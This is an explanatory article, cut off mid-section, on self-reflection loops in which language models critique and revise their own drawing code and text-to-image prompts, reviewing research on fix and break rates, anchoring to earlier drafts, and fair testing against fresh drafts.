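# Self-reflection in language-model agents: using a model's own feedback to revise drawing code and text-to-image prompts

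## The draft, critique and revision loop

A large language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. It becomes an agent when it can also act on something outside the conversation, for instance by running code and reading the result. In self-reflection, the model writes a first output (the draft), comments on it (the critique), and rewrites it using the comments (the revision). The same model does all three steps without being given the right answer. Researchers also call this procedure self-correction or self-refinement, though they differ slightly in what they include.

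The early experiments dealt mostly with prose, arithmetic and ordinary code. The same procedure applies to pictures, which a language model can make by writing a drawing program or a prompt for a separate image generator. A model checking for faults will sometimes report faults that aren't there, so revision can spoil a good picture as well as repair a bad one. Revision helps overall only if it repairs more pictures than it spoils, so experimenters track a fix rate (the share of wrong drafts that revision makes right) and a break rate (the share of right drafts that it makes wrong).

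### The loop in steps and symbols

Suppose the request is "three red circles in a row above a blue square". The draft is a short program that draws the scene. In its critique, the model works through the coordinates and finds that the third circle lies partly outside the canvas. The revision moves that circle to the left. The model then critiques the new program, and the loop continues until the model finds no more problems or reaches a set number of rounds.

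*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) puts this in compact form. Let x be the request, M the model, y_t the output after t revisions, and f_t the feedback, or critique, on that output. Each p is an instruction prompt, and ‖ joins pieces of text.

```
y_0 = M(p_draft ‖ x)
for t = 0, 1, 2, ...
    f_t = M(p_critique ‖ x ‖ y_t)
    if stop(f_t, t): return y_t
    y_(t+1) = M(p_revise ‖ x ‖ y_0 ‖ f_0 ‖ ... ‖ y_t ‖ f_t)
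```

The revision prompt includes all outputs and critiques so far, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The function *stop* either counts rounds or checks the critique for a signal, such as a score or a remark that nothing needs changing. In the second case, the model's own judgement ends the loop, and the loop ends too early if the model accepts a wrong draft, an error called false acceptance.

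The loop does not guarantee that y_(t+1) is better than y_t. When Madaan and colleagues had a model invent acronyms and score them out of 25, the totals for one title were 11, 17, 12 and 17 over four rounds. For that task they kept the best-scoring version instead of the last.

Some methods skip the written critique and ask directly for an improved version. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this direct refinement in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* In Madaan and colleagues' experiments, removing the critique lowered scores by very different amounts depending on the task. The score fell from 27.5 to 24.8 for speeding up programs, from 56.4 to 48.0 for acronyms, and from 43.2 to zero for rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment.

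### Self-Refine

Self-Refine is the simplest version of the loop. It uses one model with three prompts, for drafting, critiquing and revising, and requires no training. Each prompt contains a few worked examples, and those for the critique show feedback that identifies a specific part of the draft and how to change it. In one illustration, the draft is a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The model's critique is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n+1)/2, which the revision uses.

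Madaan and colleagues ran up to four rounds on seven tasks with the OpenAI models of the day. These are the results for GPT-4.

| Task | What the figures count (%) | Draft only | With the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | comparisons won | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | comparisons won | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Acronyms | comparisons won | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Readability of code | variables with fitting names | 27.4 | 56.2 |
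| Writing with 20 to 30 required concepts | concepts covered | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Speeding up programs | programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 points across tasks and models, but that average combines different kinds of measures. The two dialogue figures add up to 100 because they are shares of head-to-head comparisons, so the 49-point "gain" is the margin by which revisions beat drafts. The loop barely improved results in mathematics, where each problem has a right answer. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the critique, since ChatGPT reported no errors in 94% of the solutions it reviewed. When they used the answer key to choose which solutions to revise, GPT-3.5's score rose from 64.1% to 68.9%. Unlike the figures in the table, that result depends on an external label, meaning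 outside information about whether an output is right.

The gain on required concepts has a different weakness. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that the critique prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. With the original prompts, the loop raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the draft alone scored 81.8, and running the loop lowered the score to 75.1.

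Madaan and colleagues also tried a task similar to writing drawing code. They had ChatGPT lay out small web pages and then criticise them, suggesting changes such as enlarging a heading to 48 pixels or turning a background light blue. They showed before-and-after examples of these pages but did not measure the results.

### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop for agents that try the same task several times. An *actor* makes an attempt, an *evaluator* scores it, and a third component, again a language model, turns the score and the record of the attempt into a short written lesson. The lesson goes into a memory that holds one to three entries. The actor then tries again with the memory in its prompt, without any change to the model's weights.

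In one example, an agent in a simulated household must examine a mug under a desk lamp. On the first attempt, it picks up the mug but goes to another desk and doesn't find the lamp. It then writes a reflection saying that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should have looked for the lamp first. On the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1 and succeeds. Self-Refine would have edited the first attempt, whereas this agent starts over and keeps only its reflection. In the programming experiments, the agent also receives its previous program.

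The signals behind the three main results differ a good deal:

- In the household tasks, the agent completed 130 of 134, an improvement of 22 percentage points over the same agent without lessons. The simulation reports when a task is complete. A hand-written rule breaks off an attempt that runs past 30 actions or keeps repeating a fruitless one.
- On HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, accuracy rose by 20 points. After each attempt the program compared the answer with the correct one, and the agent learned whether it had matched.
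- On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the share solved rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. The model wrote up to six tests for each program and ran them, without an answer key.

Only the programming result comes close to showing a model improving on its own feedback, and that result depended on the quality of the tests. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the loop lowered the score from 80.1% to 77.1%. Programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately on 50 hard Rust problems. The plain model solved 60%, and the full method solved 68%. The score stayed at 60% with tests but no written reflection. It dropped to 52% with reflection but no tests, because the model could not detect when a program was already correct and kept editing it.

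Huang and colleagues then removed the answer key from the question-answering set-up. GPT-4's score on HotPotQA had risen from 49% to 59% when the key was used to end the loop at the first correct answer. Without the key, GPT-4 scored 43% after two rounds. Ending the loop this way prevents correct answers from being revised, so the score cannot fall. In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues classed Reflexion's question-answering experiments as unrealistic for this reason. They found no reliable evidence that, on general tasks, a model could improve its best first answer through prompting and its own feedback alone. The exceptions were a few favourable tasks, such as those whose answers split into parts that a model can check one at a time.

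### Two ways of making a picture

Drawing code is a program whose output is a picture, called its render. It can be written in many languages. An SVG file lists shapes, paths, text and colours, which a renderer converts into an image. Canvas 2D programs, written in JavaScript, paint onto a canvas command by command and can use loops to repeat an object. TikZ produces diagrams inside LaTeX documents, and Matplotlib produces charts from Python. *PixelBench* (2026), a test of pixel art, uses a typical recent set-up. The model writes a Python program, runs it in a closed-off environment, and can call a *view* command that returns the canvas as an enlarged image.

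When a text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture, the language model writes only the prompt. *GenAgent* (2026) describes the loop in notation very similar to that above. The model writes a prompt P_1 from a user's request q, and the generator returns a picture I_1 = ImageGen(P_1). The model then judges whether I_1 satisfies q. If it does, the loop ends; otherwise the model writes P_2, and so on up to a maximum number of rounds. *GEMS* (2026) applies Reflexion's memory to this setting. The model summarizes each attempt in under 100 words, covering what worked, what failed and what to try next, and uses those notes to write the next prompt.

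Revising drawing code gives the model more control over the picture than revising a prompt. If a circle is wrong, the model can change the line or two of code that draw it and leave the rest alone. When the model revises a prompt, the generator makes a new picture from the new wording, and parts that were right before may come out differently. This is presumably why the revision instructions in *GEMS* include protecting the requirements the model has already met.

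Drawing code and text-to-image prompts have different strengths even before revision. *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (Zhou, Ban and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 200 prompts, using checklists of requested objects, counts, positions and text. GPT-6 Astra writing Canvas 2D code met 85.8% of the checklist items. The image generator GPT-image-1 met 68.8%, and its successor GPT-image-2 met 90.7%. A judge model preferred the code drawings to GPT-image-1's pictures in 92.0% of comparisons on design and symbolic prompts, but in only 6.0% on people and other organic subjects.

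### What the critic has to go on

A critic of a picture, or of the text that produces one, may have better or worse evidence. From weakest to strongest:

1. The text of the draft alone, whether program or prompt. Revising drawing code on this basis, without its render, is blind revision.
2. An error message from running the code.
3. The render, or the generator's picture. To use it as an image, the critic must be a vision-language model, one that takes pictures as well as text as input. In *PixelBench*, models without image input read the canvas as a grid of characters instead.
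4. A reference picture, an answer key, a human rating or the verdict of a stronger model.

An error message and a render are both computed from the draft. In symbols, the evidence is e_t = R(y_t), where y_t is the draft and R is the interpreter or the renderer. The request x is not an input to R. If a program draws two circles when the request was for three, it will run without an error and the render will show two circles. In self-reflection, the model that wrote the program has to compare the render with the request. An external label, such as a reference picture or an answer key, adds information about what x called for that running the draft cannot produce. A stronger model's verdict may be mistaken, but it is still a judgement from outside the model under test.

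Huang and colleagues reserve "intrinsic" self-correction for a model working with no outside feedback, and Kamoi and colleagues count a code interpreter as external information. By their standards, self-correction is no longer purely intrinsic once the critic sees a render. The critic still writes its own feedback, however, since nobody has told it whether the picture is right.

In ordinary programming, tests can do part of the evaluation, such as checking that a function returns 6 when it should. Even tests that the model wrote itself can catch real errors, as Reflexion showed on HumanEval. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of TikZ diagrams, points out that such deterministic checks are unavailable when correctness depends on how the diagram looks.

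Seeing the image does not make a model's judgement of its own work reliable. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open vision-language models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged its own answer in a fresh session, with the image provided. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. This figure can't be applied directly to drawings, because the models were small and, in a side comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on everyday ones.

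### Why the loop might work, and why it might not

The argument for the loop is that checking work can be easier than producing it. For example, an equation may take several steps to solve, but checking a proposed solution takes one substitution. If a model can likewise recognise errors more easily than it can avoid them, it can find faults in work that it could not have got right at the first try.

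Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found evidence for the asymmetry in language models. In *The Future of Facts*, they taught invented facts to eight small and medium-sized models, which consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it unprompted. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar gap on real material such as old basketball scores. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this factual gap from a computational one, as with the equation, and from an aesthetic one, such as being able to recognise a great painting but not paint it. Judging a picture can involve both the computational and aesthetic gaps. Counting circles is close to computation, but there is no agreed measure for whether a tiger looks right.

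Results on self-correction have also improved since 2023, most clearly where checking is easy. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models with no outside feedback. All five improved on satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6%, and revision turned a right answer wrong in at most 2.1% of problems. On harder reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, gains were smaller or absent, and one model's revisions turned right answers wrong in 13.25% of problems. A satisfiability problem states all its conditions, so a model can check them one by one, and a request for three red circles above a blue square is somewhat similar.

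Self-critique may not improve a draft, because the same model writes the draft and judges it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, cites work suggesting that models are often no better at telling their own good answers from bad ones than at producing a good answer. Jin and colleagues give a reason to expect trouble with images in particular. To check a count or a position in a picture, a model may have to reread a detail it misread before, so it has to solve the same problem again, now with a plausible wrong answer in view.

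Models may struggle to correct errors partly because the errors are their own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. Across 14 open models without special reasoning training, the chance of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error appeared to be the model's own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of that gap. If this were the only cause, a better prompt or a fresh session would fix the problem.

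Other results suggest a deeper overlap. When Tsui presented models' real errors as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Jin and colleagues hid who had written each answer, and all six models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models'. When a model solved the problem again without seeing the wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time.

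A different model may not share the first model's blind spots. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had generated. Reviewing in a fresh session did not significantly change how well that model found the errors. One review by the same model plus one by a strong outside model caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model. But two reviews by the outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

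## Testing whether revision corrects more than it breaks

### The break-even rule

To find out whether revision helps, an experimenter scores every draft as right or wrong, runs the loop, and scores every revision by the same rule. Let a be the share of drafts that are right, f the fix rate and b the break rate. Wrong drafts make up 1 − a of the total, and revision repairs a share f of them. Right drafts make up a, and revision spoils a share b of those. The change in accuracy is therefore

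```
change = (1 - a)f - ab
```

and revision helps only if

```
f/b > a/(1 - a)
```

The right-hand side is the number of correct drafts for each wrong one. It is 1 at 50% accuracy, 3 at 75%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. So at 90% accuracy, a model must be nine times as likely to fix a wrong drawing as to break a correct one. If 900 of its 1,000 drawings are correct, and revision fixes half of the wrong ones but breaks 6% of the correct ones, it fixes 50 and breaks 54. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that at 95% accuracy, a break rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if revision fixes every error.

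The formula is simple accounting, so it holds for any method of revision. Its two rates depend on the model, prompt and tasks, and can change a lot when one of those changes. Reitich had two models solve 500 arithmetic problems again after reading each other's solutions. Llama 3.2 fixed 32 answers and broke 114, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral fixed 263 and broke 10, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Each model read the other's solutions, so this wasn't self-reflection, but the same count applies when a model reads its own.

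For a loop of several rounds, *Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the fix rate f and the break rate b stay constant. Accuracy then moves towards f/(f + b), the level at which fixes and breaks cancel out. Revision therefore raises accuracy if it starts below this level and lowers it if it starts above. If f is 4% and b is 2%, the level is 67%.

Wu and colleagues measured how often revision fixed wrong answers and broke right ones on competition mathematics, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model that got 53.8% of first drafts right. When the model saw its full previous solution in each of ten revisions, it fixed 3.8% of wrong answers per round and broke 2.0% of right ones, and accuracy ended at 63.6%. When it saw a solution to a different problem instead, the fix rate rose to 14.4%, but the break rate rose to 13.8% and accuracy ended at 50.6%, below where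 it started. A high fix rate may therefore mean only that the model changes its answers often.

### Two rates in practice

Stav and colleagues, whose tests of intrinsic self-correction produced the gains on satisfiability puzzles described earlier, published enough detail to calculate both rates. They tested five models: Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model (version 3 on some tests and 2.5 on others). On the satisfiability puzzles, a single prompt asked the model to check its draft against every condition and give a corrected answer. The model wrote a separate critique first on two harder sets: BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level questions. No prompt revealed whether the draft was right.

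Mistral Large solved 81 of the 234 satisfiability puzzles on the first attempt. Revision fixed 76 answers (32.5% of all puzzles) and broke 5 (2.1%), which raised accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0%. On 400 multiple-choice questions from BBEH, the same model fixed 34 answers (8.5%) and broke 39 (9.75%), and accuracy fell from 27.75% to 26.5%. Stav and colleagues report fixes and breaks as shares of all items, whereas f is the number of fixes divided by the number of wrong drafts, and b is the number of breaks divided by the number of right drafts.

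| Model and test | a (%) | f (%) | b (%) | f/b needed | f/b found | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, satisfiability | 34.6 | 49.7 | 6.2 | 0.53 | 8.0 | +30.3 |
| Mistral Large, BBEH multiple choice | 27.75 | 11.8 | 35.1 | 0.38 | 0.33 | −1.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 25.0 | 3.5 | 5.25 | 7.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0 | 12.4 | 77.3 | 0.12 | 0.16 | +2.5 |

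Revision changed 73 of Mistral's 400 BBEH answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, for a net loss of five, which is well within chance. In the bottom row, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 22 right answers on Humanity's Last Exam, and revision broke 17 of them. Accuracy still rose because there were 178 wrong answers, and revision corrected 22 of those. If revision broke right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rates, a model that started at 90% accuracy would end up at about 22%. A gain from a low starting point is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell its good drafts from its bad ones.

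Stav and colleagues also examined which tasks gain most from revision. BBEH consists of 23 kinds of task, and two judge models scored each kind from 1 to 100 for how easily someone could check a proposed answer. The rank correlation between this score and the gain from revision, averaged over the five models, was 0.65 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). The correlation between the gain and the amount of reasoning a task needs was 0.54. Counting objects scored 70 for checkability and gained 10.1 points, while recommending films scored 8 and lost 4.3. Logic-grid puzzles were an exception, scoring only 36 but gaining the most, at 16.2 points. Geometric Shapes, a task about which shapes a string of SVG drawing commands would produce, scored 32 and lost 2.1 points. That is a small loss on a small set of questions, but a model must also work out what the code draws when it revises drawing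 code without seeing the render.

The BBEH gains need some discounting because the first prompt told the models to answer with just a letter or a short string, whereas the revision prompt let them think step by step. Some of the improvement may come from this extra reasoning, which a better first prompt would have allowed in the draft. Tasks that need a lot of reasoning would benefit most, so the 0.54 correlation is especially doubtful. Huang and colleagues had found a similar fault in Self-Refine's prompts.

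Codenames, a word game in the same study, resembles picture-making in having no single right answer. A player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to three words out of six. The results show that how often a model revises doesn't determine whether revising helps. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85.0% of its clues, and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29.

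### Answer keys and the result of 2023

Some early experiments, including Reflexion's on HotPotQA, used an answer key to end the loop. In the formula, such a key sets b to zero, and the change in accuracy becomes (1 − a)f. After t rounds, accuracy is

```
1 - (1 - f)^t (1 - a)
```

which approaches 100% for any fix rate above zero, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows. A model that starts at 60% and fixes a tenth of its wrong answers per round would reach 86% after ten rounds. Random changes would do it too, given enough rounds.

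In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that the models they tested no longer improved their reasoning when they revised without an answer key. Reitich has since used the published totals to work out how many answers revision could have fixed and broken. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4 had 191 right answers before revision and 183 after it. Only nine drafts were wrong, so revision fixed between 0 and 9 answers and broke between 8 and 17. When the answer key protected right answers from revision, the total rose to 195, so revision fixed exactly four.

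This was a severe test because, with 191 right answers and nine wrong ones, f would have to be 21 times b for revision to break even. But the high starting accuracy can't explain the whole result. On the HotPotQA questions described earlier, GPT-4 started near 50%, where f only has to be about equal to b, and it still lost accuracy without the answer key.

Later work confirms that a generic request to find faults can do harm, but it also shows that models can sometimes improve their own answers. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. On 30 competition problems, asking for a critique and then an improvement did worse than the instruction "Please re-answer", and with the critique prompt, Qwen3 models' accuracy sometimes fell from round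 to round. But all five of Stav and colleagues' models improved on the satisfiability puzzles without a key, and so did Wu and colleagues' model on competition mathematics. Wu and colleagues presented the earlier solution neutrally, as a previous attempt, and asked the model to solve the problem independently. Telling it to check and correct the attempt instead cut the fix rate from 3.8% to 2.1% and left accuracy about three points lower. The failure that Huang and colleagues found thus seems to depend on the task and the prompt's wording, rather than being a general limit on what models can do.

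### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

A low fix rate can have several causes. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, divides self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and repairing it. If a drawing has two circles instead of three, the model has to notice that a circle is missing, find the loop that stops one step early, and change the loop's limit without disturbing the square below.

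If the model revises only the drafts it has flagged as wrong, both rates split into factors:

```
f = (share of wrong drafts flagged) x (share of those repaired)
b = (share of right drafts flagged) x (share of those spoiled)
```

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives this identity for a system that checks scientific claims against reference values, but the algebra is the same when a model checks its own work. In the earlier example, 900 of the 1,000 drawings are right. If the model flags half of the 100 wrong ones and repairs 60% of those, it makes 30 fixes. If it also flags a fifth of the right ones and spoils a fifth of those, it makes 36 breaks, so accuracy falls by 0.6 points even though the model repairs most of the faults it finds. With half as many false alarms, it would make 18 breaks and accuracy would rise by 1.2 points. Locating faults poorly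 lowers the repair rate and can raise the spoil rate, since an edit in the wrong place leaves the fault where it was and may damage something else.

Li measured parts of this process on 500 of the harder problems from a school mathematics set, and tested detection and repair only on the wrong answers.

| Model | First-draft accuracy (%) | Wrong answers | Detected | Repaired | Repaired with a hint about location |
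|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0 | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4 | 168 | 137 | 45 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 | 148 | 15 | 43 | 19 |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired 43 answers although it had recognised only 15 as wrong. This is possible because Li tested detection and repair with separate prompts. The repair prompt asked the model to check every step of its solution, and a model that works through a problem again can reach the right answer without noticing its earlier mistake. The product rule above does not hold for a loop that sends every draft back for revision.

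The hints came from the models' own attempts to identify the wrong step. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku corrected fewer answers with hints than without, and DeepSeek-Chat corrected slightly more, although Li writes that hints hurt all three. Li did not score whether the hints identified the right step. The hints may have been wrong, or even a correct hint may have kept the model on its original line of reasoning.

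Li's main claim is that stronger models are worse at repairing their own errors because more of those errors are misunderstandings rather than slips in arithmetic. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's. The experiment is too small to support the claim, though it is plausible. A model with 94% accuracy on 500 problems makes only 30 errors. Five repairs out of 30 is 16.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 35%, and the rates of both other models fall inside that range. At that accuracy, it would take 2,800 problems to collect as many errors as GPT-3.5 Turbo made. Tests of a strong model on drawings would face the same shortage of errors and would need either many more requests or harder ones.

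Because Li left out the right answers, the experiment also can't measure how often revision breaks a right answer or how often a model mistakenly flags one as wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo detected 137 of the 168 wrong answers, but a model that called every answer wrong would have detected all 168, so the count alone doesn't establish that GPT-3.5 Turbo can tell right answers from wrong ones.

### The pull of the earlier answer

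When a model revises, its context (the text it reads before responding) usually still contains the old draft. This can keep the new answer close to the old one, an effect called anchoring.

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, isolated this effect in four open models. They first collected questions that each model had answered wrongly from memory. They then asked each question again with the same passages containing the right answer, both with and without an earlier turn in which the model had stated its wrong answer as fact. The earlier turn lowered accuracy by zero to two points in three of the models. In the fourth, Nemotron, it lowered accuracy by 16.1 points, as 102 right answers became wrong and only 18 wrong answers became right.

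Those models were given passages containing the right answer, unlike a model working from its own feedback. Pagadala and colleagues also tested passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, and the earlier wrong answer then had a much stronger influence. The models repeated it in 81.8% of their definite answers when the earlier turn stated it flatly, and in 58.6% when the earlier turn called it a best guess. Drafts that express uncertainty therefore seem easier to revise.

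Anchoring makes a model more likely to keep its earlier answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model received advice on borderline questions, sometimes after a replay of its own earlier reasoning and answer. Without the replay, wrong advice made 28% to 40% of correct answers wrong. With the replay, a short wrong note overturned only 1.9% of correct answers, but a short correct note fixed only 23.3% of wrong ones. When the note included an argument, false arguments overturned 20.5% of correct answers and true arguments fixed 71.4% of wrong ones. This suggests that in a revision loop, a critique with reasons will change the model's answer more often than a bare verdict, whether or not the critique is correct.

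Removing the draft can help a model abandon a wrong answer, but it can also introduce new errors. *AhaPro* (2026) tested this with two Qwen models on rebus puzzles, in which pictures stand for words or sounds. When the models had gone wrong partway, the experimenters deleted their earlier reasoning and kept the picture and a note of the conflicting evidence. The models then stuck to their wrong answers less often, by 31.7 and 38.6 percentage points. But most of the new answers were also wrong, so repairs rose only slightly, and the models made more errors on puzzles they had been getting right. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that two methods of reducing the influence of earlier errors helped, but models still did worse than with a clean start.

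Anchoring lowers both f and b, so whether it helps depends on a. When Wu and colleagues let their model keep only its previous final answer, without the working, the fix rate rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, but the break rate doubled and accuracy came out about four points lower. Starting over probably does even more harm with drawing code, since a program with one misplaced circle contains many lines worth keeping.

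### Spending the same tokens on fresh drafts

A loop that gains ten points over a single draft has also used several times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Those tokens could have been used to generate more drafts instead. The equal-budget test therefore compares the loop with a set of fresh drafts that together use the same number of tokens, each written from the original request without access to earlier attempts.

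*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023) applied this kind of accounting to programs that a model repairs after they fail, and found that repair was often no better than drawing more independent samples. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) extended the comparison with a control modelled on the placebo in a drug trial. Three sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder model wrote Python functions for 378 tasks, with up to eight retries for each failure. In one group of retries, the model was given only the original task. In a second, it was given the failed program and told only that the program was wrong. In a third, it was also given the test output, and in a fourth, it had to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting.

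| Model size (parameters) | No retry (% solved) | Fresh drafts | Failed program and bare notice | Test output added | Written diagnosis added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Repair from test output raised the smallest model's score by 12.2 points compared with no retry, while fresh drafts raised it by 18.3. For the largest model, the scores for fresh drafts and the best form of repair were too close to tell apart, but repair with a written diagnosis used 2.5 times as many output tokens. The test output had no detectable benefit over the bare notice at any model size.

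Verma attributes the penalty to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh drafts. The penalty shrank as first drafts improved. In a comparison that included a second family of models, the bare-notice condition fell 13.8 points behind fresh drafts for the weakest model and 1.9 points behind for the strongest. Current leading models write far better first drafts than any of these, so the result may not carry over to them. In every condition, the loop ended once a program passed the tests used for scoring, so revision could not break a correct program and the comparison measures only fixes.

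Gu and colleagues found a similar gap in larger reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the same number of solutions, fresh attempts beat a chain of revisions on both competition mathematics and programming. Giving the chain the same voting or selection step as the fresh attempts didn't close the gap. Context length didn't explain it either, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt left accuracy unchanged. The difference was that the chains produced less varied solutions. With earlier solutions in view, the models reasoned much less and often copied them, sometimes word for word. In one chain, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as both its seventh and eighth answers, with nearly the same working, when the right answer was 735.

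Other experiments favour revision. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) gave a Qwen3 model equal token budgets for revision and voting on graduate-level science questions, and revision scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher. Wu and colleagues' revision chain overtook a vote among ten independent answers at its fifth attempt, with 68.6% fewer tokens, and led by 2.13 points when the two used about the same number of tokens. On one of their problems, three of 11 independent answers agreed on 1/10 and only two gave the correct 63/256, so the vote chose the wrong answer, while the revision chain reached the right one on its last attempt. Training can increase revision's advantage. In *PAG* (2025), a small model trained to correct itself did better on mathematics with a vote over eight drafts, each revised once, than with a vote over 64 unrevised drafts.

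Part of the disagreement comes from what each experiment held equal. Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions. This gives fresh attempts more tokens, because a revision is usually shorter: the model doesn't work everything out again. In the two experiments that matched tokens, revision looks better. The prompts also differed, and Wu and colleagues' neutral wording may explain some of their advantage. These results don't show which method is better in general, and a claim about drawings needs its own equal-budget test.

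That test is harder to run for pictures because fresh drafts are useful only if something can choose among them. An experimenter can take the most common numerical answer or the program that passes its tests, but no two drawings of a tiger will match exactly. If an outside judge picks the best of, say, 20 fresh drawings while the revision loop has to return its last revision, the comparison favors the fresh drawings. Either the model under test or the outside judge should pick from both the fresh drawings and the revisions.

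### A checklist for a fair test

- **Decide in advance what counts as right.** For a picture, this could be that it meets every item on a list drawn up from the request. Score drafts and revisions in the same way, with a judge that plays no part in the loop. Score some unchanged pictures twice, because an inconsistent judge will record fixes and breaks where nothing has changed.
- **Follow each item through the loop.** Report how many went from wrong to right, from right to wrong, and stayed as they were. Two averages cannot provide this, as the reanalysis of GPT-4's 191 and 183 right answers showed.
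- **Include right drafts, and enough wrong ones.** Without right drafts there is no break rate, and with 30 wrong ones the fix rate is little more than a guess.
- **Give the drafting prompt everything the revision prompt has.** This covers the full instructions and the same freedom to reason before answering.
- **Keep outside verdicts away from the model.** An answer key must not decide when to stop, and the prompt must not disclose that a draft is wrong. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), small models that heard only that their answer was incorrect gained 2.45% on average. Some of that was automatic, since on a yes-or-no question the news gives away the answer.
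- **Compare the loop with fresh drafts at the same token cost.** Use the same method of selection for both. For text-to-image prompts, also run the original prompt again, because the generator may produce a better picture by luck.
- **Count drawing code that fails to run separately.** Otherwise a gain that comes only from code that newly runs will look like better drawing.

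## Revising drawing code without seeing the picture

Blind revision needs neither a renderer nor a model that accepts images, but the model has to work out what the picture looks like from numbers and commands. In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tried it with text-davinci-003 (Davinci for short), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models of the time that could read and write only text.

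### The Vision Check-up experiment

The wider aim was to find out how much a model learns about the visible world from text alone. Sharma and colleagues put together three sets of requests, from easy to hard:

- 1,500 arrangements of shapes, such as two orange prisms and five blue spheres, sampled from more than 400,000
- the 1,000 most frequent objects in ADE20K, a collection of labelled photographs
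- 1,000 captions from MS-COCO, another photograph collection, including one about a chef beside a counter with jars

The models drew in Matplotlib, TikZ, turtle (a Python library that moves a pen around the canvas) and Processing (a graphics language built on Java). After the first draft, the experimenters gave the model its own program back, told it that this code "does not accurately represent the [concept]", and asked, "How can you do better?" The original request replaced "[concept]". The model wrote a new program, received it back with the same prompt, and continued for up to 20 rounds. The experimenters never asked for a separate critique, so the procedure is close to what Kamoi and colleagues call direct refinement.

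To score the renders, Sharma and colleagues used CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers (vectors) that can be compared. The more closely the vectors for a picture and a caption point in the same direction, the better CLIP rates the match. Sharma and colleagues compared each render with every caption in its category and recorded how high the true one ranked:

```
percentile = 100 x (captions that match the render less well than the true one)
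                 / (all captions in the category)
```

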